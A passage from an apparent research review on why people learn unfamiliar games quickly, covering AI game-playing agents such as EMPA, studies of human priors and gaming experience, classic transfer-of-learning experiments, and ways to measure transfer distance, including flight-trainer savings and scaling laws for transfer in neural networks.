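A player who wins all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 0.005. One who wins two levels in 250,000 steps scores 0.0000032, about 1,600 times less. By this measure, the DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 of the 90 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. Most of that gap arises because the program is still pressing buttons at random during the thousand steps a person takes to finish the game.

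The researchers' own program, EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent), was within a factor of ten of human efficiency in 79 games, sometimes ahead and sometimes behind. They had built a good deal of knowledge into it:

- It receives a list of objects and their positions, so it does not have to learn to see.
- It assumes that objects stand still, move at random, fly in a straight line, or chase or avoid something.
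- Objects affect each other only by touching, in one of 14 ways, such as destroying, collecting or teleporting.
- Objects of the same kind behave alike, and the same contact always has the same effect.
- A game is won or lost when some kind of object has disappeared from the screen.

These assumptions still leave more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible games if there are ten kinds of objects. EMPA treats them all as equally likely at the start, so its only prior knowledge is which games to rule out. It then infers which rules fit what it has seen, plans moves to bring together objects it has not yet seen touch, and breaks its goals into smaller ones. Knowledge of the rules was not enough by itself. When the researchers replaced the planned exploration with random exploration, the program failed badly in many games.

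EMPA shows that knowledge of this kind is enough for learning at human speed. It is weaker evidence that people have the same knowledge, because the researchers wrote all the games in a special description language and let EMPA consider only rules that this language can express. A person playing an unfamiliar game has no such guarantee that the correct rules are among those they can think of. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work when the program's assumptions fit the games less closely.

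People also seem to have knowledge that EMPA lacks. EMPA may keep searching for new ways to win after finding one, while people settle for the first because they know that games almost always have only one. Pouncy and Gershman (2022), in *Inductive biases in theory-based reinforcement learning*, found that people have expectations about what a game's rules are likely to be, beyond the general form that programs like EMPA assume. When Pouncy and Gershman built these expectations into a program of the same type, it learned in a more humanlike way.

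Speed of play can also limit how well people do. In *Language and Experience* (2025), people and a model-building program had ten lives in each of ten games of this sort. The median person solved nine games and the program solved all ten. In one game, where players have to plan very quickly to protect their allies, the median person completed no levels and the program completed four. A program that knew the rules from the start solved most of the games in its first life, so most of the model-building program's task was learning the rules.

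Researchers no longer have to write such knowledge in by hand. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared EMPA and eight language models with 32 people who had learned games of the same kind in a brain scanner for an earlier study by Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues. The people had 60 seconds for each level and won 75% of them. Seven of the eight language models came closer than EMPA to the human distribution of steps taken to win a level for the first time. The language models also had help, since the prompt described how grid games generally work and gave hints about discovering rules.

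### Infancy, everyday life and other games

Human priors come from at least three places, and the experiments on games only partly separate them.

Core knowledge is the set of basic expectations about objects, space, number and agents that developmental psychologists find in infants. Dubey and colleagues cite evidence that two-month-old babies expect an object to move as one connected, bounded whole. Kosoy, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Exploration*, mention a study in which 11-month-olds could explore either a new object or one that had seemed to break the rules of solidity or support. The infants preferred the second object, which suggests that they had expected it to follow those rules.

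Dubey and colleagues compared their ranking of priors by importance with the ages at which children acquire them. Children acquire the notion of an object at about two months and begin grouping things by similarity at three to five months. At around 18 months or later, they learn to recognize individual objects quickly and to tell a walkable step from a cliff. The two early priors also rank highest, though with only four priors, this would happen by chance one time in six. The match is suggestive, but it comes from a single game, and the ranking depends on the versions that removed two priors at once.

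Everyday experience teaches people about particular things, such as what ladders are for, and gives them some more general expectations. Kosoy and colleagues describe preschoolers who played with a toy that reacted to certain blocks. The children worked out whether colour or shape mattered, then used the answer to make guesses about a new toy. They had acquired a general expectation in one play session, so such expectations need not date from infancy.

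The clearest evidence from games is that masking meanings raised the time players took from 1.8 to 4.3 minutes. Turning gravity sideways added about a minute to the original time. Some of the knowledge that was masked comes from games rather than everyday life. Outside games, keys do not hang in the air, and nobody picks one up by walking into it. Someone who had used keys but had never seen a video game would know that the key goes with the door, but might not know how to take the key. Because the experiment masked both kinds of knowledge at once, it cannot show how much each helped.

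Games also have conventions that people can learn only from other games, or from someone who plays them. The blog post *how basic is basic gaming literacy* (2017) gives the example of a green bar next to a red one on the screen. An experienced player knows at once that green means stamina, while a newcomer might take it for health.

The best experimental evidence for such conventions is the version with reversed arrow keys, which looked exactly like the original but took players about a minute longer. Some of that delay may have come from the ordinary expectation that a key pointing left has to do with leftward movement. Dubey and colleagues also mention the beliefs that games have goals and that moving up and to the right usually means progress, but they did not test them. Researchers have paid even less attention to levels and lives. Tsividis and colleagues told their players in advance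 that each game had several levels and that they could restart a level if they got stuck, so players did not need to know this already.

Game makers can use a tutorial to teach conventions that players don't know. *The Impact of Tutorials on Games of Varying Complexity* (Andersen, O'Rourke and colleagues, 2012) tested tutorials in three games on more than 45,000 players. Tutorials increased play time by up to 29% in the most complex game but made no significant difference in the two simpler ones, which players could apparently work out by trying things. However, the study measured how long people played, and playing longer does not necessarily mean understanding the game better.

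### Do experienced players learn new games faster?

If gaming conventions matter, people who play a lot should have an advantage in a game they have never seen. In *Past Gaming Experience and Cognition as Selective Predictors of Novel Game Learning*, Smith, Bhaskar and colleagues (2020) had 107 adults aged 18 to 77 play two unfamiliar games for 40 minutes each. In one they drove a tank through a war zone, and in the other they ran a sushi restaurant. The researchers combined how far each person got with how quickly their scores rose.

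Experienced players learned both games faster, even after the researchers adjusted for age and gender. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, weekly hours of play correlated at 0.52 with learning the tank game and 0.41 with learning the restaurant game. The correlations for how strongly people thought of themselves as gamers were 0.58 and 0.33. Older people learned both games more slowly, and age made a bigger difference than either hours of play or thinking of oneself as a gamer.

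Smith and colleagues then tested which measures of gaming experience predicted success in one game after controlling for success in the other. Thinking of oneself as a gamer now predicted success only in the tank game, and weekly hours of gaming predicted it only in the restaurant game. They conclude that experience helps more selectively than it would if playing many different games gave people a general ability to pick up new tasks, which they call "learning to learn". The results also don't establish whether the experience or the skill came first. People who pick up games easily may play more because they enjoy being good at them.

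Assigning people to games at random avoids this problem. Zhang, Chopin and colleagues (2021), in *Action video game play facilitates “learning to learn”*, had volunteers play either action games or slower games for 45 hours. Both groups then learned two laboratory tasks. In one, they judged which way a striped patch was tilted. In the other, they followed a stream of letters and a stream of squares, and reported when an item matched one from a few steps earlier.

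In two studies, the first with 25 people and the second with 52, the action players learned the two tasks faster. The differences in the second study were large, at 0.83 and 1.15 standard deviations. The action players in that study also expected more mental benefit from their games, but the researchers found no sign that this expectation explained the result. About a quarter of the recruits dropped out of each study, which could have made the groups less comparable.

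The action players in the second study started out no better on either task but improved faster. In the first study, the action players did start out better with the striped patches. If the second study's pattern holds for games, this kind of experience would help little in the first moves of an unfamiliar game and more as play goes on, whereas knowing what a green bar means helps immediately. But Zhang and colleagues tested learning on laboratory tasks, and it has yet to be shown that the benefit extends to new games.

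*Differences in characteristics of two aspects of procedural learning* reports nearly the opposite pattern. Action gamers responded faster overall, but sensitivity to statistical regularities improved more with practice in people who did not play. The study is weaker evidence about the effects of gaming because it compared people who had chosen to play with people who had not, but it suggests that the answer depends on which kind of learning researchers measure.

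Children have less experience than adults, but they too can learn a good deal by exploring on their own. Kosoy and colleagues let children explore a three-dimensional maze on a computer, then asked them to find a sweet in a second maze with the same layout. Children who had seen about 71% of the first maze needed 66 steps on average, while those who had seen about 22% needed 95. These results are preliminary, and the children who explored more may simply have been better with the controller.

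In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) had 26 children, aged eight and over, and 24 adults play Crafter, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. They played for up to 20 minutes without being told what to aim for. Adults did better on four of five scores, such as how much of the map they covered and how many of the possible achievements they reached. Programs that learned by reinforcement needed more than 100 times as many steps to come close to human performance.

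The adults' lead cannot be due to more of them having played similar games. Crafter resembles Minecraft, which 77% of the children but only 54% of the adults had played, so Crafter was partly familiar to most people in the study. Only about five adults and two children had never played a video game, too few to show how people manage without knowing any gaming conventions.

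## How far human learning transfers

Experience with older games helps with a new one only if what people learned from them carries over. Psychologists have studied how much learning carries over between tasks since 1901, and many experiments found surprisingly little, but adults pick up unfamiliar games in minutes.

### Shared elements

Schools used to defend teaching Latin and mathematics on the grounds that working hard at them would make pupils more attentive and better at reasoning in everything else. Thorndike and Woodworth tested this idea in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901) by training people on one small task and measuring how well they did on similar tasks before and after.

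Thorndike and Woodworth asked six people to guess the areas of pieces of paper. The six then practised on rectangles, looking up the true area after every guess, and repeated the first test. Compared with their first test, five of the six did better on rectangles than on triangles, circles and other shapes. One person's average error fell to about a quarter of its earlier size on rectangles but grew by 18% on the other shapes. Even on rectangles, part of the benefit depended on the practice routine. Another person was off by about 2 square centimetres at the end of practice but by 6 in the final test, which used rectangles of similar sizes without revealing their true areas.

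The gains from practice in reading for detail were just as narrow. One person spent about 250 minutes marking every verb in pages of English text, and became 30% faster and made half as many errors. When the same person marked other parts of speech, the time fell only from 43 minutes to 41, and errors rose from 15 to 50.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task probably improves another only where the two have identical elements. People who practised marking words that contain both e and s later gained most in accuracy on words with s and p and words with e and r, which each share one letter with the practised pair. An element can also be a habit of thought. For example, someone who discovers that they tend to underestimate the size of shapes can correct for this with any shape.

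The experiments, which the researchers call "rough", had only a handful of participants, and some of the test pages were harder than others. But later work has found training effects that are just as specific. *Learning and Transfer*, a chapter by a committee of the US National Research Council, describes a student who practised remembering strings of digits for more than a year. He could repeat about seven digits at first and 70 or more by the end. With letters, he could still repeat only about seven, so his memory had not improved in general. He knew many running times, and had learned to hear a string such as 3591 as a mile in 3 minutes 59.1 seconds.

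The same chapter describes a 1908 experiment that shows why it matters what counts as an element. Two groups of children threw darts at a target 12 inches under water, and one group also learned how water bends light and makes the target appear in the wrong place. Both groups did equally well at that depth. When the experimenters moved the target to 4 inches, the children who knew about refraction did much better. The physical task had changed equally for both groups, so the useful shared element must have been the principle of refraction, which only one group had learned.

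### Counting shared rules

Thorndike never defined an element precisely enough for anyone to count them. The psychologists Singley and Anderson found a way to do so in an experiment they published in 1985 and developed further in a book of 1989. Their unit was the production rule, an instruction of the form "if this is the situation, do that". Taatgen, in *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills* (2013), describes the experiment in detail. It had four steps:

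1. Write out the knowledge that each text editor requires as a set of rules. One rule for the editor Emacs might be "if the next job is to delete this line, press Control-K".
2. Find the rules that two editors share, and give more weight to those that people use often. If a page of corrections in a new editor calls for 100 uses of rules, and the user already knows the rules for 40 of them, the predicted transfer is 40%. (These figures are invented.)
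3. Teach people one editor, then switch them to another.
4. Compare the time they save on the new editor with the time that practice on the new editor itself would have saved.

The participants were students at a secretarial school who could type well but had never used a text editor. They worked three hours a day for six days, correcting pages with six marked changes each. Two of the editors, ED and EDT, showed a single line at a time and took typed commands. Emacs showed a whole page, with a cursor that the user could move.

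Beginners with the text editor ED needed 115 seconds per correction on the first day. By the third day, people who had used ED throughout needed 44 seconds, a saving of 71 seconds. People who had spent the first two days on another editor, EDT, needed 46 seconds when they switched to ED, a saving of 69 seconds. Two days of practice on EDT therefore produced 97% of the improvement that two days on ED did.

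Singley and Anderson tested the predictions using only the time people spent planning, because their typing hardly improved. The last column of the table comes from a model that Taatgen built later.

| Planning task | Switch | Measured transfer | Predicted from shared rules | Taatgen's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting to the right line | ED to EDT | 87% | 68% | 81% |
| | EDT to ED | 91% | 75% | 90% |
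| | ED or EDT to Emacs | 61% | 39% | 66% |
| Changing the line | ED to EDT | 105% | 90% | 90% |
| | EDT to ED | 99% | 85% | 92% |
| | ED or EDT to Emacs | 62% | 27% | 57% |

(A figure above 100% means that people who switched did slightly better than those who had used the same editor all along.)

The rule count correctly predicts that the two line editors help each other more than they help with Emacs. But its predictions are all too low, and far too low for Emacs. Taatgen argues that a whole rule is too large a unit. To delete a line, a user types a full stop and a d in ED, a d in EDT and Control-K in Emacs. The three rules differ only in these final keystrokes. In each editor, the user reads the instruction, recognizes the job and produces the right command. Taatgen split the rules into small steps, such as comparing two items or copying one into memory, and let the model combine them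 through practice. In all six comparisons, the model matches the measurements at least as well as the rule count does. But Taatgen knew the measurements when he built the model, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

Smaller units also allow transfer between tasks that have nothing visible in common. Taatgen gives the example of counting from 2 to 5 and answering "Is a canary an animal?" In both, a person moves along a chain of remembered facts (2, 3, 4, 5, or canary, bird, animal) and stops at the target. His model learns the second task faster after learning the first.

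The approach has also worked in at least one other experiment. *Transfer between text editors* (1987) reports that a model of production rules predicted training times for two screen editors that differed only in whether the user named the action or the object first.

### Knowing something and thinking of it

The secretarial students knew that they were still editing text, but people often have useful knowledge with no sign that it applies. *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) studied this with a puzzle about a doctor who has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way, and weaker rays would affect neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

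Some participants first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined, and the mines will explode if the whole army takes any one road. He divides the army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive at the same time.

Without a story, 8% of 50 students solved the puzzle. Of 47 who had read about the general and knew that the story might help, 76% solved it, counting incomplete solutions. Gick and Holyoak then hid the connection. They had 27 students memorize the story along with two irrelevant ones, as if for a memory experiment, and gave them the puzzle after a short break. Twelve students got a hint that one of the stories might help, and 11 of them (92%) found the solution. Of the 15 who got no hint, three (20%) found it, and two of them said they had not thought of using the stories.

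The hint did not tell the students which story to use or how to use it. Both groups also recalled about 33 of the 43 statements in the story about the general. So nearly everyone could have applied the story, but most of those without a hint either did not retrieve it or did not notice that it was relevant.

Gick and Holyoak's groups were small, but the effect has appeared in more than one experiment. According to Pedone's (2001) summary of their 1980 and 1983 work, about 10% of people solved the puzzle on their own, about 30% after reading the story, and a further 50% or so after the hint. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the 1980 experiment and also found that the hint made a significant difference.

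People are more likely to make the connection if they have already put the idea in general terms. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that in the 1983 study, people who had drawn a better general idea from the stories were more likely to solve the puzzle, both before and after the hint. This may be because a problem that doesn't involve soldiers can still remind someone of the idea if they remember it as "split up a force and bring it together at the target".

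Not all transfer depends on noticing a connection. In Day and Goldstone's experiments with the swinging ball and the city, matching goals helped even students who reported no similarity between the two tasks. But those students were controlling something step by step, while solving the doctor's puzzle takes a single idea.

The hint was also unusually easy to follow, because a student had only three stories in mind and could try each one. Gick and Holyoak point out that trying every memory would be impractical in everyday life, where almost anything a person remembers might be useful.

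### The case against far transfer

The psychologist Douglas Detterman thought such results showed that transfer is rare. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* (Schwartz, Bransford and Sears, 2005) quotes a 1993 passage in which he wrote that "most studies fail to find transfer" and that the others find it only by very generous criteria. He defined transfer as the degree to which people repeat a behaviour in a new situation. By that definition, a student who needs a hint to use a story has not transferred much.

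Later research on mental training gave sceptics of far transfer more evidence. A 2008 study reported that people scored higher on a test of reasoning with visual patterns after practising a memory task in which they had to spot items that matched one from a few steps earlier. Taatgen notes that several attempts to replicate this result failed, and that a large 2010 study also found no far transfer, although some other training studies did find it.

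The psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet ran a series of meta-analyses, combining the results of many studies of training in chess, music, video games and working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it). People generally got better at the tasks they practised and at very similar ones. Any gains in general reasoning or school subjects were small, and they shrank to almost nothing when the comparison group had also done an engaging activity. This suggests that many of the apparent gains came from people expecting to improve, or trying harder because they were getting special attention.

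The theory of identical elements offers a simple explanation for the chess results. According to *Learning and Transfer*, a world-class player knows some 50,000 patterns of pieces. Those patterns took tens of thousands of hours to learn, and they don't help with algebra.

Sometimes, though, learning fails to transfer because people learned too little. In the 1980s, schools taught children the programming language LOGO in the hope of improving their thinking. Many studies found no benefit, but researchers who checked how much LOGO the children knew found that it was often too little to be useful anywhere. One team therefore explicitly taught children the steps for finding an error in a program, and told them that the same steps would help them correct written directions. The share of correct directions rose from 33% to 55%. This result shows that the children could apply the method to a different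 kind of material, although Detterman could rightly object that they had received a hint.

### Far in what way?

Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci argued in *When and where do we apply what we learn* (2002) that the two sides in the debate over far transfer were comparing "apples and oranges". One study may test people on a new subject after five minutes, and another on the same subject after five years. Both could be called far transfer, but averaging their results would not tell us how far learning transfers.

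They proposed nine dimensions on which studies can differ, three about what a person transfers and six about when and where the person transfers it. The table shows how these dimensions apply to the version of Gick and Holyoak's experiment in which students memorized three stories.

| Dimension | What can vary | From the general to the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | A fixed procedure or a general principle | A general principle |
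| Performance change | Greater speed, greater accuracy or a different approach | A different approach |
| Memory demands | Only carrying out what one has learned, or also having to recall it and see that it fits | Recalling, seeing the fit and carrying out; the hint makes the first two easier |
| Knowledge domain | The subject | Far: from war to medicine |
| Physical context | The place | Near: the same setting |
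| Temporal context | The time in between | Near: a few minutes |
| Functional context | The purpose of the activity | Fairly near: from a memory exercise to solving a problem |
| Social context | Working alone or with others | Near: alone both times |
| Modality | The format | Near: written text both times |

When people failed to use the general's solution, the transfer required was therefore far mainly in subject matter. The hint changed little except the memory demands, but it raised the success rate from 20% to 92%. Labeling the experiment simply as near or far transfer would leave out this effect of memory demands.

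Context can also matter when the subject stays the same. *Learning and Transfer* mentions Brazilian street children who could do arithmetic when selling things but could not answer similar questions in a school setting.

Chen and Klahr (2008), in *Remote Transfer of Scientific Reasoning- and Problem-Solving Strategies in Children*, reduced the nine dimensions to three. In their scheme, the distance between two tasks depends on how similar the tasks are, how similar the surroundings are, and how much time has passed. Task similarity includes both superficial features, such as the characters in a story, and structure, meaning how the parts relate to each other. The doctor's puzzle shares its structure with the story but few superficial features, the surroundings are almost the same, and the interval is very short.

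Chen and Klahr's scheme is easier to use than Barnett and Ceci's, but it puts the students with and without a hint at the same point, because it has no dimension for memory demands. It is better, though, at separating tasks that differ in structure. Gick and Holyoak also wrote a version of the story in which the general sends his soldiers down several roads to put on a parade for a dictator. With a hint, only 49% of students solved the puzzle after reading this version, compared with 76% after reading the attack version. Both versions require transfer from a military story to a medical puzzle, after the same interval and in the same format, so Barnett and Ceci's dimensions would hardly separate them. Chen and Klahr's scheme can, because the parade version shares less of its structure with the puzzle.

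Chen and Klahr used the scheme to look for transfer under conditions that had rarely been studied. They taught scientific reasoning strategies to children aged four to ten, then tested them in different settings seven months to two years later. One strategy was to change only one thing at a time in an experiment, which would be just as useful to someone trying out the buttons in an unknown game. Chen and Klahr report that children can transfer such strategies over months and even years. This is consistent with the failures of memory training, because a strategy for running experiments is useful wherever there is something to test, while practice at remembering a sequence of squares may mainly teach people to remember such sequences.

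### When experience gets in the way

A well-learned method can also lead people to overlook a better one. In a set of puzzles by the psychologist Abraham Luchins, a person must use three jars to measure out an exact amount of water. Suppose the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the goal is 100. The solution is to fill the 127-unit jar, then pour from it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 units.

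After five puzzles that can all be solved by the same method, people get one with jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a goal of 20. The old method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but it is much quicker to fill the first jar and pour off 3 units. According to *Learning and Transfer*, people who had done the five earlier puzzles were very likely to keep using the long method, while people who had skipped them used far more direct methods. Because the long method still works, the harm would show up in a test that counted pours but not in one that recorded only whether people got the right amount.

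Changing a familiar rule can hurt experts more than novices. Robert Sternberg and Peter Frensch had expert and novice bridge players play altered versions of the game against a computer. Some changes were superficial, such as new names for the suits. In a deeper change, whoever played the lowest card in a round started the next one, instead of the winner as in ordinary bridge. Only the deeper change hurt the experts' play more than the novices'.

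The experts' larger drop in performance makes sense if they plan several rounds ahead, because those plans depend on who will lead. A novice who thinks only about the next card has no such plans to disrupt. The experts may still have played better than the novices after the drop, since they started from a higher level.

Counting the rules that two tasks share cannot explain these losses, because the lowest possible count is zero, which predicts no transfer. To predict harm, a researcher would also have to count the old rules that still seem to apply in the new task but lead to the wrong action.

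The early harm that Perkins and Salomon describe can turn into a benefit. Schwartz and colleagues note that people learning a new skill, such as using a different word processor, often show negative transfer at first and positive transfer after some practice.

### A short course and a lifetime

Studies of training can find almost no far transfer even if people transfer a great deal, because the studies compare people who took a course with people who did not. Both groups have decades of experience with objects, stories, school and often games. Whatever they transfer from that experience raises both groups' scores equally, so the difference between the groups reflects only what the course added.

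Suppose a new game requires 50 pieces of knowledge, and a typical adult already has 45 of them. A ten-hour course teaches four of the 50, but the typical adult already has three of those. People who took the course now have 46, and everyone else has 45. Comparing the two groups would show almost no transfer, even though both started the game with at least 90% of the knowledge it requires.

The numbers are invented, but Taatgen describes a study of arithmetic with a similar result. People who practised simple additions became slightly faster both at these and at adding numbers with several digits, but the researchers found little transfer from the first to the second. They explained that the participants were already very good at simple addition before they started. Knowing 7 + 5 is still useful for adding larger numbers, even if further practice at such sums helps little.

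On this view, adults learn new games fast because most of those games resemble something they have practised for years. If so, people should slow down when a game stops resembling anything familiar. When Dubey and colleagues hid everything familiar about the objects in a platform game, players' average time rose from 1.8 minutes to about 20. People with more gaming experience should also learn new games faster, as they did in the study by Smith and colleagues, though that study could not establish that the experience was the cause.

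A third test is whether people make better use of things they have met many times than of a story they read once. Chen and Klahr describe studies that used tales nearly every child in one culture hears repeatedly and children in another rarely hear. The researchers gave people from both cultures problems that resembled the tales, years after those who knew the tales had heard them. Chen and Klahr count the results as evidence of transfer across long intervals and very different settings. Gick and Holyoak's students, by contrast, had three minutes to study the story about the general. The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies used different problems and people from two cultures differ in more than the tales they know.

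Games also make it easier to recall relevant knowledge. The doctor's puzzle does not mention soldiers or roads, so nothing in it brings the general to mind. In a game, a picture of a key gives the player a hint as soon as it appears on the screen. Chen and Klahr cite extensive research showing that such superficial resemblances help children retrieve what they know. These resemblances can also remind people of the wrong thing, as in the game whose dangers are drawn as coins and ice cream.

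Part of the conflict has nothing to do with nearness. Students who tried the doctor's puzzle had to find the answer with no way of testing their ideas. A player who guesses wrong in a game sees what happens and can try something else. Schwartz and colleagues show how much this can matter with a study in which fifth-graders and college students had to plan how to increase the number of bald eagles in their state. Both groups' plans were useless, so the students' extra years of education seemed to have contributed nothing. The experimenter then asked what they would like to know. The children asked what eagles eat and what size they are. The college students asked what kind of ecosystem supports eagles and what had caused their problems in the first place. Their education had not given them an answer, but it had apparently prepared them to find one. (The study did not go on to check whether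 the better questions led to better plans.)

Thorndike and Woodworth had already warned in 1901 that their tests measured how well people did after training, not how fast they could improve, and that training might help people improve faster even where it didn't raise their scores. In the second study by Zhang and colleagues, action gamers started no better than others on two laboratory tasks but learned them faster. Most of the training studies that sceptics cite tested people before and after a course, so they could easily have missed faster learning.

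Nearness to past experience is only part of the explanation. The students who learned a new text editor received instructions for it each day, and Taatgen's model starts with all the steps it needs for every editor. The shared-rules theory and its successor therefore explain how old skills speed up a task that someone has already described to the learner, but a player of an ARC-AGI-3 game has to discover what the task is. Even if every piece of the game resembles something familiar, the player has to pick the right pieces from a lifetime of memories and combine them in a way nobody has practised. Gick and Holyoak's students often failed to pick out the one piece they needed, though they had memorized it minutes earlier.

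The amount of past experience does not by itself predict how fast someone will learn. Older people have had more time to gain experience, yet in the study by Smith and colleagues they learned new games more slowly. Much of their experience may not have been relevant, since many of them grew up without video games, or they may have reacted more slowly.

The claim that people learn a game quickly because it is near to something they already know also risks becoming impossible to refute. People quickly learned the 90 games of Tsividis and colleagues, in which every object was a plain coloured block. Those games don't look like anything in everyday life, but a defender can say that they are near to it in a more abstract way, because objects move, collide and block each other. That may well be true, but as Goodman argued, any two things are alike in some respect, so a defender can always find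 a resemblance after people have learned a game quickly. Researchers can test the claim only if they decide how near a game is before anyone plays it.

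## How to measure transfer distance

Transfer distance is how far a task is from what a given learner already knows, according to some stated measure. To test whether people learn games faster when the games are closer to what they know, researchers need to measure that distance before anyone plays. The oldest measures compare how long different groups took to learn a task, so they work only afterwards. Other measures count the training data that earlier learning replaces, or compare descriptions of the tasks.

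### Time saved

Psychologists usually express transfer as percent savings. Payne (1982), in *Conducting Studies of Transfer of Learning*, a guide for researchers who study pilots, gives the formula:

percent savings = (C − X) ÷ C × 100

The percentage saved is 100 × (C − X) / C, where C is the average time a control group needs to reach a set standard on the new task, and X is the average for people who first trained on something else. Researchers can also count attempts or errors. If the control group needs 10 hours in an aircraft and people who trained in a simulator need 5, the simulator saved 50% of the aircraft time. A negative result means the earlier training made the new task harder to learn, which is called negative transfer.

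High savings suggest that the new task is close to the old one for these learners, even if the tasks look different. The National Academies' *Transfer* describes two experiments at opposite extremes. In one, speakers of both English and German repeated a sentence 12 times as fast as they could, then said it in the other language just as fast as on the last repetition, although their mouths had to make completely different movements. In the other, people practised sums such as B + 2 = D with ten letters of the alphabet. Each step through the alphabet took 486 milliseconds at first and 45 after 12 long sessions. When they got ten new letters, they were almost as slow as at the start, apparently because they had memorized the answers for the old ones.

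The figure also depends on the baseline. The typists who switched from the text editor EDT to ED took 46 seconds per correction, 60% less than the 115 seconds beginners took. Singley and Anderson put the figure for the same switch at 97%, because they compared this saving with the saving from practice on ED itself. The editors therefore seem moderately close by the first measure and almost identical by the second.

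Percent savings also ignores how long the earlier training took. A simulator that saves five hours in the air looks equally good whether the student spent five hours in it or fifty. The psychologist Stanley Roscoe therefore proposed the transfer effectiveness ratio, which divides the time saved by the time spent on the earlier task, S:

transfer effectiveness ratio = (C − X) ÷ S

The ratio is 1 if five hours in the simulator save five hours in the aircraft, and 0.1 if saving those five hours takes fifty in the simulator.

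Povenmire and Roscoe (1972), in *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, measured both quantities in student pilots with no flying experience. They randomly assigned the students to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a ground-based flight trainer, alongside lessons in a small aeroplane. The table gives the average flying time of those who passed the final check.

| Hours in trainer | Hours in aeroplane | Percent savings | Transfer effectiveness ratio | Saved by each extra trainer hour |
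|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.4 | | | |
| 3 | 40.3 | 11% | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 38.6 | 15% | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 37.9 | 16% | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The trainer resembled the aeroplane equally closely for every group. But as students spent more time in the trainer, percent savings rose and the transfer effectiveness ratio fell. If either number measured the distance between the two tasks, that distance would have changed with practice.

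The ratio is more useful for Roscoe's purpose of deciding how much simulator training to buy. An hour with an instructor cost $16 in the trainer and $22 in the aeroplane, so a trainer hour was worth buying if it saved at least 0.73 hours of flying. Povenmire and Roscoe found that additional trainer time stopped being worth buying between the fourth and fifth hour.

The savings may also have depended on factors unrelated to either task. In 1969, successful students with 11 hours in the same type of trainer had saved 11.0 hours of flying. The comparable figure for 1972, which uses a fitted learning curve instead of the final check, was 7.2 hours. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the researchers suspected a real decline. By 1972, the trainers often broke down and the instructors had lost patience with them. *Incremental transfer and cost effectiveness of groundbased flight trainers*,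 by Rantanen and Talleur, reviewed 19 such studies spanning 56 years and still found it difficult to draw clear conclusions about how best to use the trainers.

### What a lifetime of experience saves

To measure how much everyday knowledge saves in a new game, researchers would need a control group of adults who know nothing about objects or ladders. The masked platform game of Dubey and colleagues offers a substitute, because its players could not use some of what they knew. Their completion times can stand in for C, and the time for the original game, 1.8 minutes, for X:

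- Meanings of objects: (4.3 − 1.8) ÷ 4.3 = 58%
- All object priors: (20 − 1.8) ÷ 20 = 91%

These figures are rough. Players of the masked games still knew what keys and ladders were, and may have lost time looking for them among the coloured blocks, which a person who had never seen a key would not have done. Each version also had different players, and those who played the hardest one were paid more.

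Since the average of 20 minutes is probably too low, the true savings from all object priors are probably above 91%. But percent savings changes little at this end of the scale. If the true average were 40 minutes, the savings would rise only to 95.5%, even though the game without the priors would be twice as hard as the 20-minute average suggests.

We also cannot add the savings from different priors. Masking only the affordances, such as which surfaces can bear weight, gives savings of 62%. Adding the 58% for meanings would give 120%, but the two percentages are shares of different totals, 4.7 minutes for affordances and 4.3 minutes for meanings. We therefore cannot use such figures to divide a person's advantage into parts.

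A saving can be negative without limit but can never exceed 100%. People took 4.3 minutes with plain blocks and 6.1 minutes in the version that drew dangers as coins and ice cream, which is a saving of −42%. A misleading picture that tripled the time would give −200%.

Despite these problems, percent savings shows that distance depends on the learner. In the smaller game, which both people and a program played, people needed about 3,000 inputs with the familiar pictures and 6,500 with the redrawn ones, a savings of 54%. The program, which had no prior learning, needed about 4 million inputs for either version, so its savings were close to zero.

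### Training data replaced

Researchers can have a true control group if the learner is a neural network, because they can train another network of the same size from scratch. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, used such comparisons to measure transfer in units of data. They trained networks of many sizes to predict Python code. Some networks started from scratch, while others had already trained on ordinary text or on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages.

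Suppose a network that has read a lot of text trains on 1 million characters of Python, and then predicts Python as well as a fresh network does after 10 million. Its earlier reading has replaced 9 million characters. Hernandez and colleagues call this quantity the effective data transferred, and found that it follows a simple law as long as Python data is scarce:

D = k × F^α × N^β

D is the effective data transferred, and F is the number of Python characters used in fine-tuning, the stage when the pretrained network trains on Python. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, excluding those that only encode words and their positions. The researchers fitted the other three values, k, α and β, to their results. For networks pretrained on text, k was 19,000 and α was 0.18. For those pretrained on text and other code, k was 210,000 and α was 0.096. β was 0.38 in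 both cases.

The next table works out the law for a network with 40 million parameters.

| Pretraining | Python characters in fine-tuning | Effective data transferred | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 300,000 | 142 million | about 470 |
| Text | 3 million | 215 million | about 70 |
| Text and other code | 300,000 | 546 million | about 1,800 |

Pretraining helps most when there is little data to train on afterwards. With ten times as much Python data, the effective data transferred grows by only half, so its ratio to the Python data falls from 470 to about 70. Pretraining that includes other programming languages transfers almost four times as much as pretraining on text alone, which fits the intuition that Python is closer to other code than to English.

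The law describes a trend over a wide range of sizes, and individual results can be far from it. For the case in the first row, the researchers measured a ratio of about 1,000, twice what the law gives.

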